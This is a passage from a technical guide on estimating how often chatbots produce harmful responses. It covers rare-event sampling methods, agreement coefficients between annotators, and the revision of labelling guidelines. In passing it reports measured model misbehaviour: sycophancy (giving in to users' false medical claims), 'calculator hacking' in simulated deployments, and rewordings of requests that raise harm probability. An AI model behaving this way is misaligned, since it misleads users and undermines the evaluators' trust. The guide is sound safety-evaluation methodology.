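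**The risk model changes.** A new or outdated risk model doesn't bias the estimate if the evaluator uses the selection chances that applied when the sample was drawn. Recalculating old weights with the new model's scores would cause bias. In simulations of a risk model that had become much worse at recognising violations, the bias stayed below 0.3% of the rate, but the interval widened by 63%. Kish's effective sample size hardly changed, because the loss of precision came from finding fewer violations. Pinterest stores the weights with every sample. Whenever it updates the risk model, it measures the rate with both the old and new scores and checks that the estimates agree within their uncertainty.

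**Someone redraws the strata after seeing the labels.** Suppose the evaluator uses the best split and finds 41 harmful conversations among the 205 flagged ones and one among the 795 unflagged, for an estimated rate of 0.52%. The unflagged one scored just below the classifier's threshold, so the evaluator lowers the threshold slightly, which moves it into the flagged stratum. If the evaluator then gives it the weight of a flagged conversation, the estimated rate falls to about 0.41%, although the chatbot and the labels haven't changed. The conversation should keep its original weight, because the weight depends on its chance of selection when the sample was drawn. The new threshold can apply from the next sample onwards.

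## Estimating harms too rare to appear in ordinary testing

Stratified and weighted sampling only help if the log contains some harmful responses. A model that responds harmfully to a certain kind of request once in 100,000 attempts may show no harm in any test of practical size, yet it would produce about ten harmful responses a day if it received a million such requests daily. To measure harms this rare, researchers usually study a single prompt. The population is then all the responses the model could give to that prompt, and the harm rate is the probability that a randomly generated response is harmful.

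### Where plain repetition runs out

The simplest method is to send the same prompt many times and count the harmful responses. If the probability p of a harmful response is 1 in 100,000, the chance that 100,000 responses contain no harm is (1 − 0.00001)^100,000, or 37%. The standard error as a fraction of p is roughly 1/√(np), where n is the number of responses, so reducing it to 10% takes about ten million responses, of which about 100 would be harmful.

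In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) generated 10,000 responses to each of 313 harmful requests from the safety test StrongREJECT on five open-weight models. For comparison, they generated one response per request by always choosing the most likely next word.

| Model | Requests with a harmful response, one attempt | After 10,000 attempts |
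|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A judge model labelled the responses, and with this many attempts even a very low error rate can distort the results. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 at random, a safe model would appear to give a harmful response to 63% of requests. Olmo's low figure suggests that the judge rarely makes this mistake on Olmo's responses, but it may do so more often with models that word their refusals differently.

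### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws responses from a second model, in which the harmful behaviour is more common, and then corrects for the switch. The evaluator weights each response by the ratio of its probabilities under the two models:

p̂ = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

Here k is the number of responses, h(xᵢ) is 1 if response xᵢ is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(xᵢ) is its probability under the model being tested (the target), and Q(xᵢ) is its probability under the second model. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The estimate is unbiased as long as the second model can produce every harmful response that the target can.

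Suppose the target responds harmfully with probability 1 in 10,000, and the second model makes each of those harmful responses 2,500 times as likely, so 25% of its responses are harmful. Every harmful response has a weight of 1/2,500, or 0.0004. If 125 of 500 responses from the second model are harmful, the estimate is 125 × 0.0004 / 500, which is 0.0001, with a relative standard error of about 8%. Plain sampling would need about 1.7 million responses to match that precision. With 500 responses, it would have a 95% chance of finding no harmful responses.

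#### When a few weights decide the result

In practice, a second model doesn't make every harmful response more likely by the same factor. Suppose the target gives two kinds of harmful response, each with probability 5 in 100,000. The second model gives the first kind 25% of the time and the second kind once in 10,000 responses, so the weights are 0.0002 and 0.5. In 95% of runs of 500 responses, the second kind never appears and the estimate is about 0.00005, half the true value. In most of the remaining runs, it appears once, which adds 0.001 and makes the estimate about ten times too high. The method is still unbiased, but almost every run gives an estimate far from the true rate.

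Kish's effective sample size, applied to the harmful responses, reveals the problem only in the second case, when it falls from 126 to about 1.1. In the first case all the observed weights are equal, so the measure shows no problem. A few huge weights are therefore a clear sign of failure, but their absence doesn't show that the estimate is sound. A better check is to repeat the estimate with a second model that is built differently.

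Long responses make this worse because the token ratios multiply. If the two models' probabilities differ by 5% in the same direction on every token, the weight of a 200-token response is off from 1 by a factor of about 17,000.

### How well it works

Angell and colleagues used 10% of the requests to choose one second model for each target, then drew 1,000 responses per request from it. They mixed some of the target's token probabilities into the second model so that it could produce anything the target can. The estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain responses. Overall, the researchers report that the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and could estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses.

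They also measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, using 20 leading but innocent questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

The check is weakest for the rarest harms. If the true probability of harm is 1 in 10,000, there is a 37% chance that 10,000 plain responses will include no harmful ones, and the comparison left out requests where no harm was found. One harmful response in 10,000 gives a Clopper-Pearson interval from 0.00025% to 0.056%, so agreement with it is weak evidence. Some of the published estimates are as low as 5 in a trillion, which no plain sample could confirm.

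Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, avoided this problem by choosing events whose probabilities they could establish independently. They tested more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion, on two small models. For events between one in 10 million and one in a billion, their version of importance sampling was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even after accounting for training the second model. With 128 responses per estimate, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability. That is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion, but not to detect a halving of the rate. Most of the events were whether certain tokens appeared, which is much easier to define than harm.

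Another approach is to extrapolate from less safe models. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend the target with a less safe version of it in varying proportions. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, fit a straight line to the logarithm of that rate, and extend the line to the unblended target. On Qwen 3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than plain sampling and did better than their version of importance sampling. They scored the methods on how well they separated prompts that produce harm at least once in 100,000 responses from prompts that never do, and did not score the accuracy of the estimated probabilities. The straight-line relationship is also only an empirical pattern.

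### Sampling only from the original model

Weighted ensemble sampling needs no second model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) start many responses at once and pause them at regular intervals. At each pause, they group similar partial responses, then copy some from small groups and drop some from crowded ones. The copies share their group's weight, so the group's total weight stays the same.

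For example, 1,000 partial responses start with a weight of 0.001 each. At the first pause, 990 look ordinary and ten look suspicious. The evaluator generates 500 continuations from each group, giving each ordinary one a weight of 0.00198 and each suspicious one 0.00002. If 50 of the suspicious continuations and none of the ordinary ones end up harmful, the estimated harm rate is 50 × 0.00002, or 0.1%. This estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, but poorly chosen groups make it imprecise. The 500 suspicious continuations come from only ten partial responses, so they provide much less information than 500 independent responses.

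In a test on toxic stories from a small model, the best grouping was 2.2 times as efficient as plain sampling. Grouping by the harm score alone was 0.38 times as efficient, because the opening of a story reveals little about its ending. The better versions grouped early openings by the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while writing. Applying the same efficiency formula to the published spread of results gives about 0.6 for Angell and colleagues' method, so it did worse than plain sampling on this task. The reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000 rests on about 13 toxic stories in a million, so small differences in the methods' average error are meaningless. The reported comparison on Llama-3.1-8B used harm probabilities between 0.25% and 3.8%, which plain sampling can estimate well enough.

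A clearer advantage of the weighted ensemble is that its samples remain useful if the definition of harm changes. When Liu, Didier and colleagues widened the definition of a toxic story so that the true probability rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000, the weighted ensemble estimates from the old samples were off by 1% to 14%. The importance sampling estimate was 58% too low, because its second model was tuned to the old definition and rarely produced the newly included stories.

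### Which errors matter more

A method that is usually slightly too high may be better for safety than one that is more accurate on average but sometimes misses a danger. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, show that the ranking of methods can depend on this choice. They use a penalty for estimating p when the true probability is q:

∫ from q to p of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt

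The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, whereas a penalty based on logarithms would be infinite. The exponent α sets how heavily the penalty weighs underestimates relative to overestimates. Ignoring ε, an estimate ten times too low gets the same penalty as one ten times too high when α is 1.5, and 4.8 times the penalty when α is 2.

In tests on three small models, the paper's own method did best or tied for best when the penalty parameter α was 1.5, but an older method that tends to overestimate did better when α was 2. The tests measured how often random inputs make a given token the model's most likely output, not how often a single prompt leads to harm. Still, because the ranking depends on the penalty, an evaluator should choose the penalty before comparing methods.

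### When only the outputs are available

Outside evaluators usually can't see a commercial model's token probabilities or internals. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RareTrap, a method that needs only the model's outputs. However, RareTrap measures a different probability. It estimates how often machine-generated prompts cause extreme behaviour, using a population of prompts defined by another model's vocabulary.

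The method breaks a rare event into more common steps. For GPT-5.4, the event was a response of at least 20,000 tokens. A tenth of the first 1,000 prompts led to responses of about 3,700 tokens or more. The method then generated variations on those prompts and kept only those whose responses also passed 3,700 tokens. In the resulting set, 13.1% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 10% × 13.1%, or 1.3%. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the estimated probability of reaching the same length was 0.03%.

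This approach relies on intermediate levels of harm, so it suits excessive length and repetition, which come in degrees, but not harms that are simply present or absent. The choice of prompt population also changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, and Eshra and colleagues warn against treating the estimates as deployment rates.

| Method | Access needed | Probability estimated over |
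|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Outputs | Responses to one prompt |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Model weights and token probabilities | Responses to one prompt |
| Weighted ensemble (Liu, Didier and colleagues) | Ability to pause and continue responses; internals for the best results | Responses to one prompt |
| RareTrap (Eshra and colleagues) | Outputs | Machine-generated prompts |
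| Proven lower bound (*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*) | Token probabilities and internals | Responses to one prompt |

### Proven lower bounds

The last method in the table searches for harmful responses instead of sampling them. All possible responses form a tree that branches at every token, and the probability of a branch is the product of the token probabilities along it. If the search finds two separate harmful branches with probabilities of 3 and 1 in 10 million, the model's harm probability is at least 4 in 10 million. Signals from inside the model guide the search, and the bound remains valid even if the guidance is bad, though it will be lower.

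In one experiment on Llama 3.2 3B, a search limited to 1,000 tokens proved a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the probability of harm. Plain sampling with the same budget gave a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0 to 5.2%. The experiment classed a response as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms, so a refusal that mentioned one would count. The proof assumes that a response with a harmful beginning stays harmful whatever follows, which a judge reading the whole response might dispute.

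A lower bound on the probability of harm can prove that a model is too dangerous. If the highest acceptable probability is 1 in a million and the lower bound is 1 in 100,000, the model fails. But a lower bound of 4 in 10 million is compatible with a true probability of 5%, and a bound of zero may only mean that the search covered the wrong places. Certifying safety therefore requires an upper bound. By the rule of three, establishing an upper bound of 1 in 100,000 requires about 300,000 responses, all of them harmless.

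A search can also provide an upper bound, which is 1 minus the total probability of the branches it has confirmed as harmless. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) reports proven bounds of both kinds. For long, open-ended answers, however, the probability is usually spread over so many responses that this upper bound would stay close to 100%. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, instead predict a minimum number of responses before the first unsafe one. A high minimum is evidence of safety, but it is a statistical prediction, not a proof.

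### From one prompt to a deployment rate

The harm rate in deployment is the average of the per-prompt probabilities, weighted by how often people send each prompt. Without those weights, a per-prompt probability is very weak evidence of the deployment rate. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 rewordings of each of 309 of the harmful requests, none intended to evade safeguards. For one request, Phi-4's estimated harm probability rose from about 1 in a million to 19% under the worst rewording. If one person in 1,000 used that wording and everyone else used the original, the average would be 0.019%, about 200 times the estimate for the original.

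Choosing the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates such jumps, but plain sampling confirmed that many were real. When sampled 100 times per prompt, Phi-4 gave at least one harmful response to 5% of requests in their original wording and 31% in their worst wording.

OpenAI's simulated deployments use prompts from recent conversations, which makes the mix realistic. Williams and colleagues found a correlation of 0.91 between the logarithms of the predicted and actual rates across 60 combinations of behaviour and model release. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for calculator hacking, but it would have been about 2.5 if the test environment had matched the real one perfectly. They state that the method can detect a new behaviour only if it occurs in at least about 0.003% of responses. Applying importance sampling to each logged prompt could help estimate the rates of rarer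 harms, but not harms that come from prompts too unusual to be in the sample.

A related approach forecasts the harm probability of the worst prompt instead of the average. If a share F of prompts have a harm probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds τ is 1 − Fⁿ. When one prompt in 1,000 exceeds τ, that chance is 63% for 1,000 prompts and over 99% for 5,000. A small test may contain no such prompt, so the evaluator must extrapolate. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) found that the risk of the riskiest prompts follows a power law in the number of prompts, and used this to forecast risk for sets up to 1,000 times larger than the test. It assumed that the mix of prompts stays the same.

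Angell and colleagues tested a forecast of this kind by using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst risks in the other 70%. The forecast worked well, but the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first, and almost every request had rewordings in both sets. Real users will also send requests that no test contained.

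## Measuring how far annotators agree

Every harm rate depends on someone's labels. The usual reason for trusting those labels is that two people, working separately, gave the same ones. To check this, an evaluator has two annotators label the same N items without seeing each other's answers, then sorts the results into four counts: a items that both mark harmful, b that only annotator A marks, c that only annotator B marks, and d that neither marks. Raw agreement is the share of items with matching labels:

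P_o = (a + d) / N

Raw agreement is hard to interpret on its own, because people who label at random also agree some of the time. OpenAI's clinicians, for example, agreed on 71 to 77% of responses. If they rejected half of the responses, two people labeling at random at that rate would agree 50% of the time, so 74%, the middle of the range, would be clearly better than chance. If they rejected only 15%, random labels would agree 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of the time, and 74% would be no better than chance.

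### The main coefficients

Most agreement coefficients correct for this by rescaling raw agreement:

(P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

Here P_e is the agreement expected by chance. The result is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Nobody can observe P_e directly. As *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) explains, it follows from a model of how people would label without shared judgement, and each coefficient uses a different model. In the table, p_A and p_B are the shares of items that each annotator marks harmful, and p is their average.

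| Coefficient | Two annotators, harmful or harmless | Data it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | P_e = p_A p_B + (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) | Categories, two annotators |
| Fleiss's kappa | P_e = p² + (1 − p)² | Categories, several annotators, equal numbers of labels per item |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o = (b + c)/N and D_e = 2p(1 − p) × 2N/(2N − 1) | Categories, ordered ratings or numbers, any number of annotators, gaps in the data |
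| Gwet's AC1 | P_e = 2p(1 − p) | Categories, two or more annotators |
| Gwet's AC2 | As AC1, with partial credit for near misses | Ordered ratings |
| Intraclass correlation (ICC) | σ²_item / (σ²_item + σ²_rater + σ²_residual) | Numerical ratings |

With more than two annotators, Fleiss's kappa uses the share of annotator pairs whose labels match. If three annotators split two to one, one pair in three matches. With two annotators, alpha's formula is closer to Fleiss's kappa than to Cohen's because it pools their labels. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to these measures, describes alpha as equivalent to Cohen's kappa in this case, though the difference is usually tiny.

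AC2 gives each pair of ratings k and l a weight w_kl between 0 and 1. Observed agreement is the average weight across the items, and chance agreement is

P_e = T / (q(q − 1)) × Σ p_k(1 − p_k)

where q is the number of possible ratings, T is the sum of all the weights and p_k is the share of ratings equal to k. With quadratic weights on a five-point scale, ratings one point apart count as 94% agreement and ratings two points apart as 75%. Weighted versions of kappa and alpha also give credit for near misses.

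The ICC in the table, known as ICC(2,1), is the reliability of a single rater drawn from a larger pool. With two raters, the evaluator can calculate it from the mean squares M of a two-way analysis of variance:

ICC(2,1) = (M_item − M_residual) / (M_item + M_residual + 2(M_rater − M_residual)/N)

ICC(2,k) is the reliability of the average of k raters' scores, and its formula divides the rater and residual variances by k. ICC(3,1) leaves out σ²_rater, so, like ordinary correlation, it does not reflect one rater being consistently stricter than another. This makes both poor choices for harm rates, which depend on how strict the raters are.

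### Rare labels

If two annotators label 1,000 items and disagree about 20, the results depend on how common harm is and on which annotator flagged each disputed item.

| | Rare harm, disputes split evenly | Rare harm, A flagged all disputed items | Half the items harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both harmful | 5 | 5 | 490 |
| Only A / only B | 10 / 10 | 20 / 0 | 10 / 10 |
| Neither | 975 | 975 | 490 |
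| Harm rate from A / from B | 1.5% / 1.5% | 2.5% / 0.5% | 50% / 50% |
| Raw agreement | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.96 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.96 |
| AC1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Agreement on positives | 33% | 33% | 98% |

Kappa falls from 0.96 to 0.32 although the number of disputes is the same. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and the last row helps explain it. Agreement on positives, 2a/(2a + b + c), is the chance that when one annotator marks an item harmful, the other does too. In the rare set, that happens only a third of the time. When both annotators flag the same share p of items, kappa equals (agreement on positives − p)/(1 − p), so kappa nearly equals agreement on positives when the harm is rare. AC1 instead stays close to raw agreement.

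The middle column is the most worrying for measuring a harm rate. One annotator's rate is five times the other's, yet every coefficient is within 0.01 of its value when the rates match.

Coefficients also change with the harm rate when the annotators' skill doesn't. Suppose each annotator catches 80% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent:

| True harm rate | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | AC1 | Agreement on positives |
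|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 0.65 | 0.67 | 79% |
| 10% | 95% | 0.69 | 0.94 | 72% |
| 1% | 98% | 0.35 | 0.98 | 36% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 0.06 | 0.98 | 7% |

An evaluator should therefore publish the agreement on positives and all four counts, from which readers can calculate any coefficient. No one should compare coefficients, including agreement on positives, between sets with different harm rates. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) partly follows this advice by reporting raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa, because its judge models answered "no" almost every time in some settings.

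Verbal scales hide the problem. On Landis and Koch's popular scale, a kappa of 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect", so the annotators in the example would go from fair to almost perfect just by switching to a balanced set. *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reports that Landis and Koch acknowledged their cut-offs were arbitrary.

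The agreement figures also need confidence intervals. In the example, both annotators flagged 5 of the 25 items that at least one of them flagged. Converting the Wilson interval for that proportion gives a range of 16% to 56% for agreement on positives. For Fleiss's kappa, evaluators should check which variance formula their software uses, because Gwet's *Large Sample Variance of Fleiss Generalized Kappa* shows that one built into SPSS and other packages is invalid for confidence intervals.

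### Does AC1 repair kappa or hide the difficulty?

The case for AC1 is that kappa relies on an implausible model of chance agreement. In the rare set, Cohen's formula puts expected agreement at 97%, as if the annotators might have been guessing on every item. But most of the 975 harmless items were probably obvious, so agreement on them was not luck. Gwet instead assumes that annotators are sure about most items and guess on the rest, choosing each label with equal probability. Widespread guessing would push the labels towards an even split, so Gwet estimates the share of items that involve guessing as 4p(1 − p), which is 6% here. Annotators would agree by chance on half of those items, so P_e is only 3%.

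AC1 also tends to vary less from sample to sample. *Multi-Label Agreement* cites simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which it was often steadier than several versions of kappa. They recommend it for small samples with lopsided labels. However, a coefficient can also be steady because it barely responds to the annotators' labels.

Vach and Gerke (2023) raise a similar objection in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, pointing out that 2p(1 − p) is the probability that two independent raters *disagree*. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement, and for a given raw agreement it rises as the labels become more lopsided. It can be close to 1 even when the two sets of labels are unrelated. If each annotator in the rare set had flagged 15 items at random, kappa would be about zero and AC1 about 0.97. AC1 would still be 0.97 if they had flagged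 15 items each with none in common. *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing* (2025), a paper on detecting seizures in newborns, found that AC1 no longer reflected how much the raters disagreed once one label outnumbered the other by more than ten to one. Kappa still ranged from about 0 to 1 at fifty to one.

Kappa can be uninformative too. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), which tracks AI harms through social media comments, two annotators checked samples of an automated system's output. Kappa was 0.000 in some subsets where one annotator gave every item the same label, which always makes kappa zero. The paper relies on AC1 and raw agreement to argue that the labels were reliable. But if one annotator flags nothing and the other flags 20 items in 1,000, AC1 is 0.98 even though they agree on no harmful items. Those labels give no evidence that the two would recognise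 the same harms, whichever coefficient is used.

AC1 is a fair summary of how often annotators agree on typical items, as long as readers don't treat it as a better kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of personality disorder diagnoses that Gwet co-wrote, helped make AC1 popular. Vach and Gerke criticise the study for applying Landis and Koch's scale, which was meant for kappa, to AC1, which usually gives higher values.

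### Three coefficients for the same ratings

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) shows how much the choice matters in practice. Annotators rated eight models' responses to 726 adversarial prompts on a scale from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful).

| Model | Exact agreement | Alpha | AC2 | Ratings of "not at all harmful" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.94 | 0.95 | 81% |
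| Qwen Omni | 67% | 0.91 | 0.87 | 66% |
| Qwen VL Plus | 60% | 0.86 | 0.84 | 61% |
| Pixtral 12B | 46% | 0.69 | 0.77 | 38% |
| Pixtral Large | 46% | 0.62 | 0.78 | 45% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71% | 0.36 | 0.96 | 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 64% | 0.28 | 0.96 | 89% |
| GPT-5 | 62% | 0.28 | 0.93 | 73% |

The two Claude models have the highest AC2 and two of the three lowest alphas. Ford and colleagues describe reliability as "generally strong", which fits the AC2 column. But half of the models have an alpha below 0.67, a common minimum for relying on data.

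Rare labels are only part of the explanation. About 81% of ratings were "not at all harmful" for both GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet alpha was 0.94 for GPT-4o and 0.36 for Claude. Annotators seem to have agreed on which GPT-4o responses were harmful but not on which Claude responses were. Ford and colleagues add that disagreements over the Claude models and GPT-5 were mostly between neighbouring ratings, which AC2 counts as partial agreement.

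For a harm rate, though, the gap between ratings of 1 and 2 may matter most. The study's attack success rates closely match the share of ratings above 1, so whether a response counts depends on whether it is rated "not at all" or "mildly" harmful. An evaluator should convert the ratings into the labels used for the harm rate before measuring agreement.

### Experts with different standards

Experts can disagree even after training together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 responses by four models to invented mental health messages. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with the rating scales and discussing differences, then separately scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors. Single-rater reliability, ICC(2,1), ranged from 0.09 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.30 for active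 listening. Anything below 0.40 is commonly considered poor. Averaging all three psychiatrists' scores raised reliability to between 0.22 and 0.56.

Alpha was negative for four factors. For empathy, severity of harm and likelihood of harm, the confidence interval includes zero. Only boundaries, at −0.20 with an interval from −0.24 to −0.16, is clearly worse than chance. One psychiatrist gave a score of 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while another gave mostly 3s, 4s and 5s. Two scores for the same response were therefore often further apart than two scores picked at random from the whole set, which is enough to make alpha negative even if the psychiatrists didn't rank the responses in opposite orders.

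Interviews linked these differences to the psychiatrists' clinical outlooks. The most lenient psychiatrist looked first for direct harm, and accepted a response's boundaries if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The strictest emphasised cultural context and gave high marks on boundaries only to responses that reminded users they were talking to an AI and not a professional. The third cared most about whether a response would encourage someone to seek help.

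Jafari and colleagues argue that averaging such scores creates a standard that none of the experts holds, and that more calibration might only produce conformity. Their argument is convincing for boundaries, where the psychiatrists followed incompatible rules. New instructions could impose one of those rules, but someone would still have to decide which one.

The evidence is weaker for the other factors. Nobody rated a response twice, so the study can't separate settled views from inconsistency. Low reliability can also mean that the responses were similar in quality. For example, if rater and residual variance total 0.5, the ICC is 0.67 when the item variance is 1 and 0.29 when it is 0.2. The harm scores are also hard to interpret, because the rubric makes 5 the best score but the paper presents the strictest psychiatrist's averages of 4.7 and 4.8 as signs of greater harm.

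The average deviation was slightly higher for responses that might reinforce hallucinations (0.602 points) than for suicidal ideation (0.598), although the paper reports that disagreement was greatest on suicide and self-harm. The lowest figure was 0.461, for ADHD, so experts disagreed substantially in every category.

### Sizing and drawing the double-labelled subset

Labelling every item twice is expensive, but a small random subset may contain no harmful items. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, a medical imaging study, reports a calculated sample size of 59 cases for measuring agreement. At a harm rate of 1%, a random sample of 59 items would contain no harmful ones 55% of the time.

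In *Why LLMs Give In*, Ping, Çarık and colleagues (2026) used oversampling to check a judge model's labels for medical sycophancy, in which a model gives in to a user's false medical claim. The judge labelled 1.2 million trials and found sycophancy in 4.65% of eligible ones. One of the researchers and a physician each labelled a subset of about 480 trials. Oversampling also works for comparing two annotators.

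They wanted enough trials to show that kappa was above κ₀ = 0.60 if it was really κ₁ = 0.80. For independent items, the number needed is

n = (z_α + z_β)² × P₀(1 − P₀) / ((κ₁ − κ₀)² × (1 − P_e)²)

where P₀ is the raw agreement that corresponds to κ₀. Because they chose equal numbers of trials that the judge had labelled sycophantic and non-sycophantic, P_e was 0.5 and P₀ was 0.8. The published answer of 173 implies z-values of about 1.645 each, which means a 5% risk of wrongly passing a bad judge and a 95% chance of passing a good one. They then made two adjustments:

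- The trials came from 10 medical questions, with 48 trials each. Assuming a correlation of 0.05 within questions, the design effect was 1 + 47 × 0.05 = 3.35.
- Averaging the kappas of two human raters reduced the variance to 0.75 of its value for one.

This gave 173 × 3.35 × 0.75, or about 435 trials, and they aimed for 480. They drew six trials from each of 80 strata. Each stratum was a combination of one of the 10 questions, one of two conversation structures, whether the system prompt contained the correct answer, and which of two verdicts the judge gave. A few strata had fewer than six trials, so they took all of them.

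Balancing the verdicts saved a lot of labelling. By the same formula, a random sample would need about 1,180 independent trials at a rate of 4.65%, and about 5,400 at 1%. Using only 10 questions was less efficient. With 80 questions and six trials from each, the design effect would be 1.25 and about 160 trials would be enough. The plan also depended heavily on the assumed correlation. If the correlation were 0.2 instead of 0.05, the 10-question design would need about 1,350 trials.

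After the two raters reconciled their disagreements, the kappa between their labels and the judge's was 0.866. Reconciled labels can be used to measure how well the judge matches a considered human verdict. Measuring how far the humans agreed with each other requires labels from before any discussion, which *Move Fast and Mend Things* used for its coefficients.

Labels from a balanced subset must also be weighted to estimate agreement on the full set. Suppose annotator A labels 10,000 items and flags 150. Annotator B, who can't see A's labels, labels those 150 and a random 450 of the other 9,850, shuffled together. B flags 50 of the 150 and 5 of the 450. Each of the 450 represents about 22 items, so B would have flagged about 109 of the 9,850 items that A did not flag.

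| | Raw counts in the subset | Weighted to all 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| Both harmful | 50 | 50 |
| Only A / only B | 100 / 5 | 100 / 109 |
| Neither | 445 | 9,741 |
| Raw agreement | 82.5% | 97.9% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.41 | 0.31 |

A and B flag about the same share of items when the counts are weighted, although B looks far more lenient than A in the raw counts. The estimate of 109 is uncertain because it comes from only five items, and its Wilson interval runs from about 47 to 254. An evaluator who can collect more labels should therefore add items that A passed.

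### What agreement cannot show

Two annotators can make the same mistake. If 20 of 1,000 items are harmful, and both annotators miss the same 10 because the threats use slang that neither knows but label the rest correctly, kappa is 1 and the measured harm rate is half the true one. James notes that agreement can also be high because guidelines are oversimplified or biased, or because tight deadlines encourage superficial judgements.

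Agreement within one round of labelling also doesn't show whether the next round used the same standard. Ford and colleagues tested older models with 17 annotators and their successors with 12, and their statistical model includes 29 participants, which implies that nobody took part in both rounds. The attack success rate for Claude Sonnet rose from 9% to 19% between the two versions. Part of that rise could come from stricter judgments by the second group, even if the annotators within each group agreed closely.

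Even a high kappa against careful human labels is compatible with a wide range of harm rates. In the study by Ping and colleagues, a kappa of 0.866 on a sample split evenly between the judge's two verdicts means that the humans and the judge disagreed on about 32 of 480 trials. After weighting the verdicts by their shares of the full data, the sycophancy rate would fall from 4.65% to about 4.0% if the judge had wrongly flagged all 32, and rise to about 17% if it had missed all 32. Kappa is the same in both cases, so readers need the counts for all four combinations of human and judge verdicts to see which is closer to the truth.

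## Revising the labelling instructions

Annotators often disagree because their instructions are vague or incomplete. *Thomson* (2026), a report on training language models, cites an analysis of human-evaluation guidelines from major language-technology conferences. Of those guidelines, 77% had at least one of eight kinds of flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unaddressed edge case. Better instructions can settle many disputes with little effort, but they also change what the harm rate measures, so the evaluator should revise the instructions before the main round of labelling.

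### From a pilot to a frozen version

1. Pilot the instructions on a small, varied set of items. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50. For a rare harm, the set needs plenty of suspicious items.
2. Have at least two annotators label every item without discussing it, and ask them to note which rule each label rests on. Annotators rarely keep such a record, according to *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024), and without it disputes are hard to trace to a rule.
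3. Sort the disputes by cause. If the evaluator is comparing labels with reference labels, those need checking too. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that the reference label may be the mistake.
4. Change the rule, the training or the information that annotators see, depending on the cause.
5. Test the new version on fresh items, again with independent labels. The old items are no longer a fair test because the annotators now know the answers. If 100 fresh items produce no disputes, the rule of three puts the dispute rate for similar items below about 3%.
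6. Freeze the version, store its number with every label, and save further changes for the next round. Annotators who join later should first practise on items with reference labels. If they do badly, *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) prefers revising the guidelines to retraining the people, but that would create a new version.

Language models can help find the disputed cases that deserve an expert's time. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six models label 6,595 utterances from tutoring sessions using an early draft of the instructions. Experts then labelled cases on which the models disagreed strongly and explained their reasons, and a model used the explanations to revise the draft. Models following the revised draft matched expert labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% when they followed instructions that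 experts had revised in weekly meetings over six months. However, the experts who gave the explanations already knew the task, so the method may work less well at the start of a project. The test also used model annotators, and people may need different instructions.

### Four causes of disagreement

| Cause | Sign | Repair |
|---|---|---|
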